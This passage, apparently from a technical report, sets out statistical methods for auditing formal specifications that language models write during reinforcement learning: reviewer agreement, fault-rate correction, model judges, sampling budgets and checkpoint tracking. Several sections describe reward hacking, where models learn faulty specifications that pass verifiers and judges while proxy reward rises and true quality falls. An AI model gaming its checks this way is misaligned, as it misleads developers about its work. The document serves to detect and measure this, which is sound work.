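kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 specifications. Both pass 88, both fail 4, and each fails 4 that the other passes, so they agree on 92%. Each reviewer passes 92 specifications and fails 8. If they assigned these verdicts at random, they would agree 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 85.3% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46. The second row of the table covers the case where about half the specifications fail and the reviewers still disagree on 8.

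| | Both pass | Both fail | Split | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few failures | 88 | 4 | 8 | 92% | 85.3% | 0.46 |
| Balanced | 46 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 50% | 0.84 |

The 0.46 reflects a real problem for an audit meant to find faulty specifications, because the reviewers mostly disagreed about which ones were faulty. Of the 12 specifications that at least one reviewer failed, both failed only 4.

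Kappa depends on how common failures are, so its values are hard to compare across audits or between early and late checkpoints. If the specifications improve during training, kappa can fall even though the reviewers are as careful as before. Auditors should publish the underlying counts with kappa. They should also check that each reviewer has failed at least one specification, because if both pass every specification, they agree 100% of the time but kappa is undefined.

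Few researchers report a kappa for judgments about formal specifications. Greenman and colleagues reported 0.91 between two of them who sorted the mistakes in participants' formulas into categories, such as a missing "always". The two practised for eight rounds and revised their instructions 18 times before the final test, in which each labelled 28 formulas. Reviewers who have to decide whether a specification is faulty are making a different judgment with less preparation, so they would probably agree less often. Greenman and colleagues also caution that their high score shows only that the two coders had aligned their biases.

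### Correcting a fault rate for reviewer error

The share of specifications that reviewers reject is not the share that are faulty. It depends on their sensitivity, the share of faulty specifications that they reject, and on their specificity, the share of good specifications that they pass. If the true fault rate is p, then

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for p gives

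p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, an observed rejection rate of 10% implies a true fault rate of about 6.7%. Out of 1,000 specifications, 67 would be faulty. Reviewers would reject 53 of those and 47 of the 933 good ones, so nearly half the rejections would be false alarms.

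| Observed rate | True rate at 95% specificity | True rate at 100% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 6.3% |
| 7% | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 25% |

Both columns assume a sensitivity of 80%. In the first row, mistaken rejections alone could produce the observed rate of 5%. The second row uses the fault rate that Wang and colleagues found when they reviewed 300 problems. The true rate there could be anywhere from 2.7% to 8.8%, depending on how often such reviewers reject good specifications.

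When faults are rare, small differences in specificity can greatly change the estimated fault rate. An observed rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 10.3% if specificity were 98%, but no faults if it were 90%. The simplest remedy is to require evidence for every rejection, such as a spec-testing proof that the specification allows a wrong output, or a valid input that it excludes. This should bring specificity close to 100%, and the corrected rate will then be higher than the observed one.

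The correction also widens the margin of error. If reviewers reject 10 of 100 randomly chosen specifications, the 95% interval for the observed rate runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. After correction with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it runs from 0.7% to 16.6%, even if the auditor knows both figures exactly.

Audit results can also mislead when reviewers' sensitivity changes during training. Suppose 10% of specifications are faulty at two checkpoints, but the model moves from obvious faults to subtle ones and the reviewers' sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%. If their specificity stays at 95%, the share they flag as faulty drops from 12.5% to 9.5%, so the specifications seem to have improved although just as many are faulty.

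### Model judges

A model judge can read every specification, so developers may want to use one in place of some expert reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues tested one on the Verus benchmark described earlier. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex judge 527 of its own specifications, all of which compiled. They gave it each specification with the problem description and a few tests, then compared its verdicts with the results of their full test suite.

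| | Passed all tests | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 310 | 49 |
| Judge: incorrect | 26 | 142 |

If the test results are right, the judge's sensitivity was 74% and its specificity 92%. The same counts give 86% agreement with the tests and a kappa of about 0.68. In this sample, 36% of the specifications were faulty. If only 5% had been faulty and the judge had been equally accurate, it would have rejected about 11% of specifications, two-thirds of them wrongly, and kappa would have fallen to about 0.42.

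The tests are imperfect, so some of the 26 apparent false alarms may be real faults. The 49 misses are more certain because a specific test contradicts each of those specifications. The same model also wrote the specifications and judged them, so as judge it might repeat the misreading of the problem that caused a fault. A different or newer model may do better.

These figures show that a model judge can't serve as the standard for measuring expert accuracy. The judge passed 49 of 191 faulty specifications, and an expert who rejected one of those 49 would be marked wrong. The figures don't show whether experts are better than model judges, because no expert reviewed the same specifications.

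A judge is more useful as an additional reader, if its mistakes differ from the experts'. When the judge and an expert disagree, a second expert can review the case. Reviewers should record their verdicts before they see the judge's, because a confident explanation from a model could reinforce their tendency to approve.

### Double review and adjudication

Benchmark builders commonly have two people read each specification. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents 189 Lean programming tasks. At least two authors reviewed each task and edited it where needed. This is a sensible way to improve a benchmark, but an audit is meant to estimate how many faulty specifications the model produces. Both reviewers should therefore read the original version independently and record a verdict before any discussion or editing.

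A third expert, the adjudicator, can then decide the cases on which the first two disagree. In the earlier example, 67 of the 1,000 specifications are faulty. If two reviewers each have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 110 specifications, which the adjudicator will have to read. About 3 faulty specifications will pass both reviewers and never reach the adjudicator.

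However, reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because some faults are hard for everyone to spot. In the worst case, both reviewers miss the same 20% of faults, and about 13 faulty specifications get through. Their measured agreement (kappa) would also rise from about 0.39 to 0.51 even though neither reviewer had become more accurate, so a high kappa can be a sign that reviewers are missing the same faults.

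The overlap between two reviewers gives a rough estimate of how many faulty specifications both missed. In the example of 100 specifications, each reviewer failed 8, and 4 of these were the same. If all of these failures are justified, the first reviewer found 4 of the second's 8, which suggests a sensitivity of about 50% and a total of 8 / 0.5 = 16 faulty specifications. The two reviewers found 12 between them, so about 4 remain. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. If the reviewers tend to miss the same faults, the true total will be higher than the estimate.

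### Planted faults

Auditors can measure sensitivity more directly by planting specifications with known faults among the real ones. The planted faults need to resemble the model's own. In the training runs and benchmarks covered so far, those were mostly omissions, so a good way to create similar faults is to delete a clause from a sound specification or replace a `<==>` with `==>`. Obvious faults such as `ensures true` would make reviewers look more accurate than they are.

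The number of planted items limits the precision of the sensitivity estimate. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval of 58% to 92%. With an observed rate of 10% and a specificity of 95%, the corrected fault rate could be anywhere from 5.8% to 9.4%, before allowing for sampling error in the observed rate. Catching 80 of 100 would narrow the sensitivity interval to 71% to 87%.

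To measure specificity, auditors also need planted specifications that are known to be good. A DafnyCert proof of strength is a useful starting point, but it shows only that the specification allows one output for each input. An expert still has to confirm that this output is the one the task requires, and that the precondition covers every input it should.

Planted items should look like the rest of the sample, and reviewers should not know which items are planted. Auditors should keep planting new items as training continues. If reviewers catch a smaller share of recent types of fault than of older types, the auditor can correct each checkpoint's results using a sensitivity estimated for that checkpoint.

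### Showing reviewers concrete inputs and outputs

Reviewers may find it easier to judge a specific output than to work out everything a formula allows. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example behaviours next to the specification. Greenman and colleagues suggest that asking participants for one example that satisfies a formula and one that violates it might have prevented some errors. Neither team tested its suggestion.

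One of the faulty specifications that Agarwal and colleagues collected shows why examples could help. The task was to divide a range of integers into pairs so that the numbers in each pair share no divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the numbers in a pair not both be even. That condition is necessary but not sufficient, and a reader could easily mistake it for an equivalent of the requirement. A reviewer who learned that the specification accepts the pair (3, 6) would see the problem immediately, because both numbers are divisible by 3.

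The examples should cover different parts of the specification. Ye and colleagues include a task in which a method removes the element at index 2 from [1,2,3,4,5] and should return [1,2,4,5]. Its specification has three conditions, and each of three wrong outputs violates a different one. [1,2,4] has the wrong length, [2,2,4,5] changes an element before the removed one, and [1,2,4,4] changes an element after it. If a trained model left out the condition on earlier elements, its specification would accept [2,2,4,5], and a reviewer who saw this could reject the specification without reading the formula.

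Examples can also give reviewers false reassurance, as a perfect kill rate can. Reviewers should therefore record one verdict after reading only the specification and a second after seeing the examples. Comparing the two verdicts on planted faults would show whether the examples improve accuracy or only make reviewers more confident.

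## A worked plan for choosing which episodes experts review

The plan in this section is built from standard survey statistics. None of the research groups covered so far has tried it in full.

The closest published example comes from Wang and colleagues. After training two models to write Lean specifications, they drew 50 accepted outputs from each, one per problem, with easy, medium and hard problems in fixed proportions. They hid the model's identity and the results of the automatic checks from the reviewers. Two reviewers read 60 outputs each, 20 of them in common, and agreed on all 20. They found faults in 10 of the 100 specifications, all in the part that defines valid inputs, such as a missing guarantee that the answer fits in a 32-bit integer.

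That review covered finished models. An audit during training has to choose from far more episodes.

### Size and cost

The larger of the two models, with 27 billion parameters, trained for 208 steps. Each step used 64 prompts with 16 attempts per prompt, so the full run produced 212,992 episodes. If a review takes 20 minutes, auditing 1% of them would mean 2,130 reviews and about 710 hours, or 18 weeks of full-time work for one person.

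The time needed to review 1% also depends on what one counts. Wang and colleagues' reward log lists 363,232 episodes, including extra tasks in which the model repairs a failed attempt. Of these episodes, 251,232 were specifications, and 24.68% of the specifications passed every check. Reviewing 1% of the accepted specifications, which number about 62,000, would take 207 hours. For the 720,000 episodes in Yan and colleagues' 3B run, a 1% review would take 2,400 hours.

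The extra hours would make the larger audit more precise only because they allow more reviews. If experts find 15 faulty specifications in a random 300, the 95% interval for the fault rate is about 3.1% to 8.1%, whether the pool holds 62,000 episodes or 720,000. Developers should set the budget as a number of reviews and afterwards report what percentage of the pool was reviewed.

The 20-minute figure is an assumption. The 220 hours that Yan and colleagues cite for 50 programs were spent writing specifications, at 4.4 hours per program, so they are a poor guide to reading time. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide a better guide in *CLEVER*. They wrote Lean specifications for 161 programming problems, averaging 25 minutes each, and spent another 15 minutes per problem reviewing one another's work. Some complex problems took more than an hour.

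At 15 minutes per review, the 1% audit would take about 530 hours. But the benchmark's 15-minute reviews missed some errors. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a translation of the benchmark that corrected several specification errors, and *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) mentions a separate copy with its own fixes. Reviewers will also need longer if they have to prove each rejection with a concrete input. A sensible budget would be based on timing 20 or 30 reviews of the model's own output.

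### The chance of seeing a fault

If a fault affects a share p of the pool, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Tan's reading covered only five tasks, so the chance of meeting a flaw that affects 10% of tasks was 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

The formula also gives an upper bound on the fault rate when reviewers find no faults. If 300 reviews turn up none, the 95% upper bound is the p for which (1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which is 0.99%. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of reviews.

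| Reviews | Hours at 20 minutes | 95% interval if 5% prove faulty | Upper bound if none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 2.2% to 11.2% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 100 | 3.1% to 8.1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 333 | 3.8% to 6.5% | 0.3% |

For each sample size, the last column also shows how rare a type of fault can be and still have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample. If 300 reviews find no faults, the upper bound on the fault rate is still about 1%, or 620 of the 62,000 accepted specifications. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the faults they read, the bound rises to about 1.2%.

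### Accepted episodes first

Most of the review budget should go to accepted episodes. A fault in an accepted episode has passed every automatic check and earned the full reward, so training reinforces the fault. A random sample of 300 from all specification episodes in Wang and colleagues' run would include only about 74 accepted ones. In the rest, experts would mostly confirm failures that the compiler or the tests had already found.

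A few rejected episodes are still worth reading, because training can reinforce them too. In 37% of the groups in which the 27B model wrote specifications from scratch, none of the 16 attempts passed. The reward gives partial credit, and in 88% of those groups the attempts earned different amounts. Where rewards differed, some rejected attempts scored above their group's average, so training made them more likely. The highest-scoring attempts in such groups show what the model is learning on tasks it can't yet do.

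Another reason to review rejected episodes is that some may have been rejected wrongly. About 17% of the specification episodes passed the tests and failed only at the last stage, where a model judge rates overall quality. If the judge rejects good specifications, training steers the model away from writing them, and reviewing accepted episodes would not reveal the problem. Finding no wrongful rejections in 30 randomly chosen episodes from this group would put the share of wrongful rejections below roughly 10%, which is enough to rule out a badly broken judge.

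### Random and targeted selection

Reviewers can pick accepted episodes at random or pick the ones where faults seem likely. The automatic checks described earlier give several reasons to pick an episode.

| Reason to pick it | A case it would suit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity flag | the padded game board | the reward may already penalise the flagged pattern |
| Low kill rate | the `findItem` reference, at 2/8 | depends on the mutants |
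| Lost clause | the grid search that need not find the princess | needs something to compare with |
| Judges disagree | a misreading that only one judge notices | similar judges make similar mistakes |
| Unfamiliar form | text after the end of the program | often harmless |

A script normally detects a lost clause by comparing a specification with an earlier one for the same task. Wang and colleagues' run went through its tasks only once, so there were no earlier versions. A script could instead compare the 16 attempts with one another and pick those that lack a clause most of the others have.

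*Spec-Harness* (2026) reports a study in which two PhD students rated 100 verified specifications. An automatic score based on tests and mutants matched their judgement of adequacy for 67 of them. That is too unreliable for accepting or rejecting specifications, but the score can still be a useful flag if faults are more common among the specifications it flags than among the rest.

Some flags mark more episodes than reviewers can read. Wang and colleagues had two judges from the same model family assess 79 implementation plans, and the judges' overall verdicts differed on 18% of them. If two judges disagreed as often about specifications, they would flag about 11,000 of the 62,000 episodes, and reviewers would need to read a random sample of those.

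Suppose the flags mark 5% of accepted episodes, and 40% of the flagged episodes and 3% of the rest are faulty. The overall fault rate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 3%, or 4.85%. Experts would find about 40 faulty episodes by reviewing 100 flagged ones, compared with about 5 by reviewing 100 accepted episodes chosen at random.

But the flagged reviews alone can't give the overall rate. Nor would they ever reach the unflagged episodes, which contain 59% of the faults. To get an overall rate from a sample that favours flagged episodes, the auditor estimates the rate in each group and weights it by the group's share of the pool:

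overall rate = W₁ × (faulty₁ / n₁) + W₂ × (faulty₂ / n₂)

W is the group's share of the pool, and n is the number of reviews in that group. If flagged episodes make up 5% of the pool, and reviewers find 5 faults in 13 flagged episodes and 3 in 87 others, the estimate is 0.05 × 5/13 + 0.95 × 3/87, or 5.2%. Dividing the total faults by the total reviews would give 8%.

Neyman allocation is the best way to divide the reviews for estimating the overall rate. It gives each group reviews in proportion to W × √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's fault rate. This product is 0.0245 for the flagged group and 0.162 for the rest, so 13 of 100 reviews go to flagged episodes. The table compares this with other ways to use 100 reviews. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

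| Flagged / unflagged reviews | Faults found, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the whole pool | 4.9 | 2.15 points |
| 5 / 95, in proportion to size | 4.9 | 1.99 points |
| 13 / 87, Neyman | 7.8 | 1.87 points |
| 50 / 50 | 21.5 | 2.32 points |
| 100 / 0 | 40 | no estimate |

Splitting reviews evenly between flagged episodes and the rest gives a worse estimate of the overall rate than a plain random draw. The flagged group is only 5% of the pool, so knowing its rate precisely barely improves the estimate, and the reviews used on it leave fewer for the other 95%.

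### Two budgets

Finding faults and estimating their rate place conflicting demands on the sample, so it is better to give each its own budget. Reviewers looking for faults also need the freedom to stop once a pattern is clear, follow it into similar tasks, or invent a new flag halfway through. These choices help them find faults but would spoil an estimate that depends on knowing each episode's chance of selection.

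For a run the size of Wang and colleagues', the budgets might look like this.

| Use | Reviews | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted specifications drawn at random | 300 | 100 |
| Second, independent reading of 100 of these | 100 | 33 |
| Flagged accepted specifications | 100 | 33 |
| Rejected episodes | 30 | 10 |
| Planted specifications with known verdicts | 50 | 17 |
| Total | 580 | 193 |

This is about a quarter of the 710 hours needed for a 1% audit. At the example's fault rates, reviewers would find about 15 faults in the randomly chosen episodes and about 40 in the flagged ones. The random reviews also test the flags. If most of the faults they uncover are in unflagged episodes, reviewers can use those episodes to design a new flag.

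Neyman allocation could cut the 300 random reviews to about 226 without losing precision, but it needs a guess at the fault rate in each group. A first audit has no rates to base one on, so a plain random draw is the better start. Later audits can use the measured rates, with a minimum of perhaps ten reviews per group, because a group where reviewers found no faults would otherwise get no reviews in the next audit. A bad guess makes the weighted estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

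In Wang and colleagues' 27B run, the share of episodes that passed every check, counting code-writing as well, rose from 18.4% in the first 40 steps to 45.0% in the last 40. A random draw of passing episodes from the whole run would therefore consist mostly of late ones. Drawing 75 from each quarter of the run avoids this, and the auditor can weight the quarters by size to get an overall rate.

Seventy-five reviews per quarter are too few to detect modest changes in the fault rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% between two points in training, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 435 reviews at each point, or 290 hours in total. Expert review on this scale can measure the fault rate and discover new kinds of fault, but it takes too much time to use for tracking changes from checkpoint to checkpoint.

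### Sixteen attempts at one prompt

These calculations treat reviews as independent, but reviews of attempts at the same prompt are correlated, because a hard or ambiguous description tends to mislead the model each time.

In Wang and colleagues' data, attempts in the same group strongly tend to pass or fail together. About a quarter of the specification episodes passed. If each attempt had passed or failed independently with that probability, all 16 attempts in a group would have failed about 1% of the time. In fact, all 16 failed in 37% of groups and all 16 passed in another 4%. Faults among accepted attempts probably cluster as well, since a model that misreads a description once is likely to misread it again, but nobody has published a measurement of this.

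Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of reviews per prompt and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same prompt, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (always the same verdict). Dividing the number of reviews by the design effect gives the number of independent reviews that would be equally informative. The table assumes 320 reviews and a ρ of 0.5.

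| Prompts | Reviews per prompt | Design effect | Equivalent independent reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 1 | 1 | 320 |
| 160 | 2 | 1.5 | 213 |
| 80 | 4 | 2.5 | 128 |
| 20 | 16 | 8.5 | 38 |

Reading 16 attempts at each of 20 prompts would take 107 hours and provide about as much information as 38 independent reviews. However, a reviewer who has understood one description can read the other attempts quickly. If later reviews took only a minute or two each, reading a second attempt could be worth the time.

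The simplest remedy is to draw at random from the full list of accepted episodes. With thousands of prompts in the run, 300 draws will rarely include the same prompt twice. The auditor could avoid repeats altogether by drawing prompts first and then one accepted attempt from each, but a prompt with a single accepted attempt would then count as much as one with 16. The result would be closer to the share of tasks on which the model goes wrong than to the share of accepted episodes that are faulty. Both are reasonable to measure, and the auditor can recover the share of faulty episodes by weighting each verdict by the number of accepted attempts for that prompt.

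Reading a whole group is useful in the targeted budget. If reviewers find a missing clause in one attempt, they can read the other 15 to see whether the model always omits it or left it out only once.

### Letting a model judge read everything

A model judge can read all 62,000 accepted specifications, but treating its verdicts as correct would bias the estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most existing pipelines either do this or apply rough corrections.

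Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources. The judge rates every episode in the pool, and experts review a random sample that the judge has also rated. The sample shows how far the judge is off on average, and the auditor subtracts that error from the judge's rate for the pool:

estimate = judge's rate in pool − (judge's rate in sample − experts' rate in sample)

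Suppose the judge rejects 11% of the pool. In a random sample of 200, it rejects 26 (13%) and experts reject 12 (6%). The judge's rate is 7 points too high, so the estimate for the pool is 11% − 7%, or 4%. This is lower than the experts' 6% because the sample seems to have contained more suspicious episodes than the pool as a whole.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the judge is, as long as the sample is random and nobody has tuned the judge on it. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, survey statisticians have long known the formula as the difference estimator. The method treats the experts' verdicts as correct, so any expert errors carry over into the estimate.

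Whether the method saves any work is another matter. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N)

where f is 1 if the judge rejects and 0 otherwise, Y is the same for the experts, n is the size of the sample and N that of the pool. Var is the variance, a measure of spread. With a large pool the second term hardly matters. An interval from the experts alone would use Var(Y)/n, so the judge helps only if its errors vary less than the experts' verdicts do.

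This condition is hard to meet when faults are rare. Experts then pass almost everything, so their verdicts vary little, and a judge with even a modest false-alarm rate adds more noise than it removes. With the 5% flag from the earlier example as the judge, Var(f − Y) would be 0.0585 and Var(Y) would be 0.0461, so the method would need 27% more reviews than experts alone for the same precision.

The auditor can fix this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight λ wherever they appear in the formula, as described in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026). The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the human sample alone. In the example of 200 reviews, a λ of 0.31 would give 6% − 0.31 × (13% − 11%), or 5.4%, a smaller correction than the drop to 4%.

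The table applies both versions to the 5% flag and to the model judge that Agarwal and colleagues tested on Verus specifications. The judge caught 74% of faults and wrongly rejected 8% of good specifications, in data where 36% of specifications were faulty. The middle row assumes the judge is equally accurate in a pool where faults are rarer.

| Judge | Faulty share of pool | Var(Y) | Var(f − Y) | Reviews needed, plain version | Reviews needed, best λ |
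|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% flag | 4.85% | 0.046 | 0.059 | 27% more | 14% fewer |
| Verus judge | 4.85% | 0.046 | 0.082 | 78% more | 21% fewer |
| Verus judge | 36% | 0.231 | 0.140 | 39% fewer | 47% fewer |

The judge is most useful when faults are common. At a fault rate near 5%, it would save about 60 reviews out of 300, or 20 hours. That is enough to justify using a judge that is already running, but hardly enough to justify building one. For the 5% flag, drawing 5 flagged and 95 unflagged episodes gives the same 14% saving and requires no new method.

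The gain disappears completely when the auditor chooses episodes using judges whose approval the reward already requires. Wang and colleagues' reward includes model judges, and an episode counts as accepted only if they approve. Those judges have approved every accepted episode, so the auditor can't use their verdicts to find the faulty ones and needs a judge that the reward doesn't use.

The correction also assumes that the sample and the pool come from the same source. An error measured early in training therefore doesn't apply to later specifications, especially if the model has since learned to write faults that the judge misses, so each period needs its own expert sample. The interval relies on a large-sample approximation, which is rough when the sample contains only a few faults.

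### Choosing episodes by the judge's uncertainty

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, go a step further and let a model decide which cases people label. Their method gives each episode a chance of review, π, that is larger where the model is less certain. The estimate starts from the model's prediction for every episode. For each reviewed episode it adds the difference between the expert's verdict and the prediction, divided by π:

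estimate = average over the pool of f + (Y − f) × ξ/π

Here ξ is 1 for reviewed episodes and 0 for the rest. A reviewed episode that had a 1 in 100 chance of review represents 100 like it, which keeps the estimate unbiased. If every episode has the same chance, the method reduces to prediction-powered inference. The number of reviews meets the budget on average but varies slightly between draws.

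In one of their experiments on survey, census and protein data, Zrnic and Candès report saving more than 80% of the labels. The savings will probably be much smaller in an audit of rare faults. For yes-or-no questions, they measure uncertainty as twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the model's probability of "yes", and make π proportional to it. If the model correctly gives flagged episodes a 40% chance of being faulty and the rest 3%, the uncertainties are 0.8 and 0.06. About 41 of 100 reviews would then go to the flagged group, and the standard error would be about 2.1 points, no better than with a plain random draw.

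This happens because the measure tracks the expected size of an error, while the best sampling rule depends on the square root of the expected squared error, and the two differ a lot for rare yes-or-no faults. Making π proportional to √(p(1 − p)) restores Neyman's allocation of 13 and 87 and the saving of about 25%. Zrnic and Candès describe their method as a form of stratified sampling in which the model's certainty defines the groups.

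The model's confident mistakes are a greater danger. Suppose the model rates a specification as almost certainly sound, which gives it a 1 in 2,000 chance of review. If it is drawn and proves faulty, it adds 2,000/62,000, or 3.2 percentage points, to the estimated fault rate, whereas one fault in a plain random sample of 200 adds half a point. Most samples will contain no such episode, so the estimate will usually be misleadingly low. This matters during training because the reward favours specifications that appear sound in automatic checks.

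Setting a minimum value for π limits the damage. If half the budget goes to a random draw, no episode's chance of review falls below half of what it would be if the whole budget were drawn at random. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes a way to tune the sampling rule while keeping the expected number of reviews fixed. For a first audit, random sampling plus a separate targeted budget is easier to run and explain, and the more elaborate rules would save a few dozen reviews at most.

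### What to do with the verdicts

An expert verdict can help to improve the training or to measure it. Using the same verdict for both causes trouble.

Correcting the rewards of the reviewed episodes would have almost no direct effect on training. Three hundred reviews cover 0.5% of the accepted specifications, and the model has usually finished learning from those episodes by the time the verdicts arrive. Verdicts can influence training much more if they lead to a rule or a judge that applies to every episode. For example, Wang and colleagues found ten faults in a hundred reviews, all concerning valid inputs, which their judges had not been asked to compare with the problem description. They propose a new judge to make that comparison.

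Leaving a known gap in the reward just to keep a measurement clean would be hard to defend, because the gap harms training at every remaining step and the main reason to look for faults is to fix them.

The reason to hold some verdicts back is that a model trained against a judge learns to satisfy that judge. If developers train the judge on expert verdicts, it learns the experts' blind spots along with their standards. Specifications with faults that experts overlook would then receive full reward, and they would become more common while the measured fault rate fell. Having the same experts review a fresh random sample would not reveal this, because they would overlook the same faults. Planted faults can expose the problem if someone other than the usual reviewers designs them.

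Developers can receive the full verdicts from flagged and rejected episodes and use them to write new rules, correct tasks or train a judge. They should also receive the fault rate and a description of the kinds of fault from the random sample, but not its individual verdicts as training labels. If the random sample turns up a new kind of fault, reviewers can use the targeted budget to search for more cases, and developers can build the repair from those. The next random sample then shows whether the repair worked or the model started producing a different kind of fault.

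Choosing a checkpoint by its audit result also makes that result a less reliable estimate of its fault rate. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true fault rate of 4.85% and experts review 100 episodes from each. On average, the checkpoint with the fewest observed faults will show about 2 instead of 5, by chance. Quoting that result would understate the fault rate by more than half, so the chosen checkpoint needs a new random sample of episodes before anyone reports its fault rate.

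## A worked plan for tracking specification quality across checkpoints

Expert review takes too long to repeat at every checkpoint, so tracking has to rely on automatic indicators. The plan below combines practices from published training runs with charting methods from factory quality control. None of the research groups named so far has used the whole plan.

### How reward and quality have diverged in other training runs

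The best-known curves come from models trained on human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and then optimised a language model against a proxy. The gold reward at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from the starting model's. Past a certain point, the gold reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

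Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also accounted for the amount of preference data. They found that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the divergence the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 41%. A verifier isn't trained on comparisons, so the formula sets no limit for verified-code training. It is still a reason to plot indicators against divergence as well as step number, since two runs at step 200 may have diverged by very different amounts.

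Studies with automatic checkers have found other patterns. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained one model against several flawed verifiers for 150 steps, while an exact verifier scored every attempt without influencing training. Under one flawed verifier, the proxy reward ended at 0.940 and the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the proxy reward climbed from -0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

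Quality doesn't follow a standard curve during training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement among the possibilities. Even an imperfect proxy can be harmless if it overrates every output by the same amount, because it still ranks them correctly. A developer therefore has to measure quality throughout the run.

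### A fixed panel and a fresh sample

Suppose the fixed panel has 200 held-out tasks and the model attempts each one eight times at every checkpoint, which gives 1,600 specifications each time. A change in their scores reflects a change in the model only if everything else stays the same.

| Keep unchanged | What a change could do |
|---|---|
| Prompt, temperature, length limit, number of attempts | a lower temperature makes outputs more alike and can raise the verification rate |
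| Dafny and solver versions | a newer solver may prove specifications that an older one could not |
| Time limit and machine load | a busy server causes more timeouts, mostly on long specifications |
| Mutants, references and stored inputs | harder mutants lower the kill rate of an identical specification |

Dafny can also limit the solver by the amount of work it does instead of by seconds, which is safer because the result doesn't depend on how busy the machine is. If the team has to upgrade the verifier during a run, it should rerun the saved specifications from earlier checkpoints on the new version. The team should keep every panel output for this reason, and so that a script can calculate any new indicator for the whole run so far.

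The panel gradually loses its independence as developers adjust the reward in response to its scores. To guard against this, the current model and an early baseline checkpoint both attempt a fresh sample of 20 tasks at each checkpoint, which neither the team nor the model has used before. Twenty tasks are too few to interpret alone, but ten checkpoints provide 200. If specifications hold steady on the panel but weaken relative to the baseline on fresh tasks, the panel scores are no longer a good guide to specification quality. The 512 programs that Yan and colleagues held out would be enough for a panel of 200 and fresh samples for 15 checkpoints.

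### What a rise or fall can mean

| Indicator | A rise can mean | A fall can mean | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause count | the model states more requirements | it drops requirements, or merges several into one clause | redundant clauses inflate it |
| Kill rate | specifications exclude more wrong outputs | they have weakened, or fewer outputs compile | a fixed mutant set saturates, and false specifications also score well |
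| Vacuity flags | more specifications rule out nothing | fewer do, or the model words them differently | narrow preconditions raise no flag |
| Agreement with a reference | more specifications are at least as strong as the reference | the model has lost a clause, or Dafny could not complete the comparison | a weak reference is easy to match |

A raw clause count is nearly useless on its own, but it becomes more useful if a script first removes clauses that the others imply. The script can find these with the same kind of implication proof that Yan and colleagues use to compare a specification with its reference.

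1. Split every postcondition joined by "and" into separate clauses.
2. Take one clause and have Dafny try to prove it from the precondition and the remaining clauses, for arbitrary inputs and outputs and without the program.
3. If the proof succeeds, delete the clause. Then go on to the next.

Suppose a model writes the three postconditions of the complete specification for `Max` and adds `m >= -1` and `500 <= 5000`. The raw count is five, but the reduced count is three because neither addition contributes new information. Dafny can prove `500 <= 5000` without any assumptions, and `m >= -1` follows from the clauses that make `m` either -1 or one of the elements, which are natural numbers.

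The script has to delete clauses one at a time, because two identical clauses each follow from the other and removing both would lose a requirement. A vacuous specification ends with a count of zero, so the reduced count also works as a vacuity check. If Dafny can't prove that a redundant clause is redundant, the clause stays and the count is too high. Even a correct count doesn't measure strength, since one equation may constrain the output more than five inequalities do. The count is useful mainly for comparing specifications of the same task.

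The kill rate becomes less informative as tasks saturate. If 150 of the 200 panel tasks already have specifications that reject every mutant, those tasks can't show any improvement, and they show a decline only if a weakened specification admits a mutant on the list. The looser clause "`m` is negative" for `Max` didn't admit any. Huang and colleagues note the same ambiguity when a specification rejects all of its tests. The remedy is to generate new mutants for the saturated tasks and rescore the saved specifications from earlier checkpoints, so that the whole series uses the same mutants.

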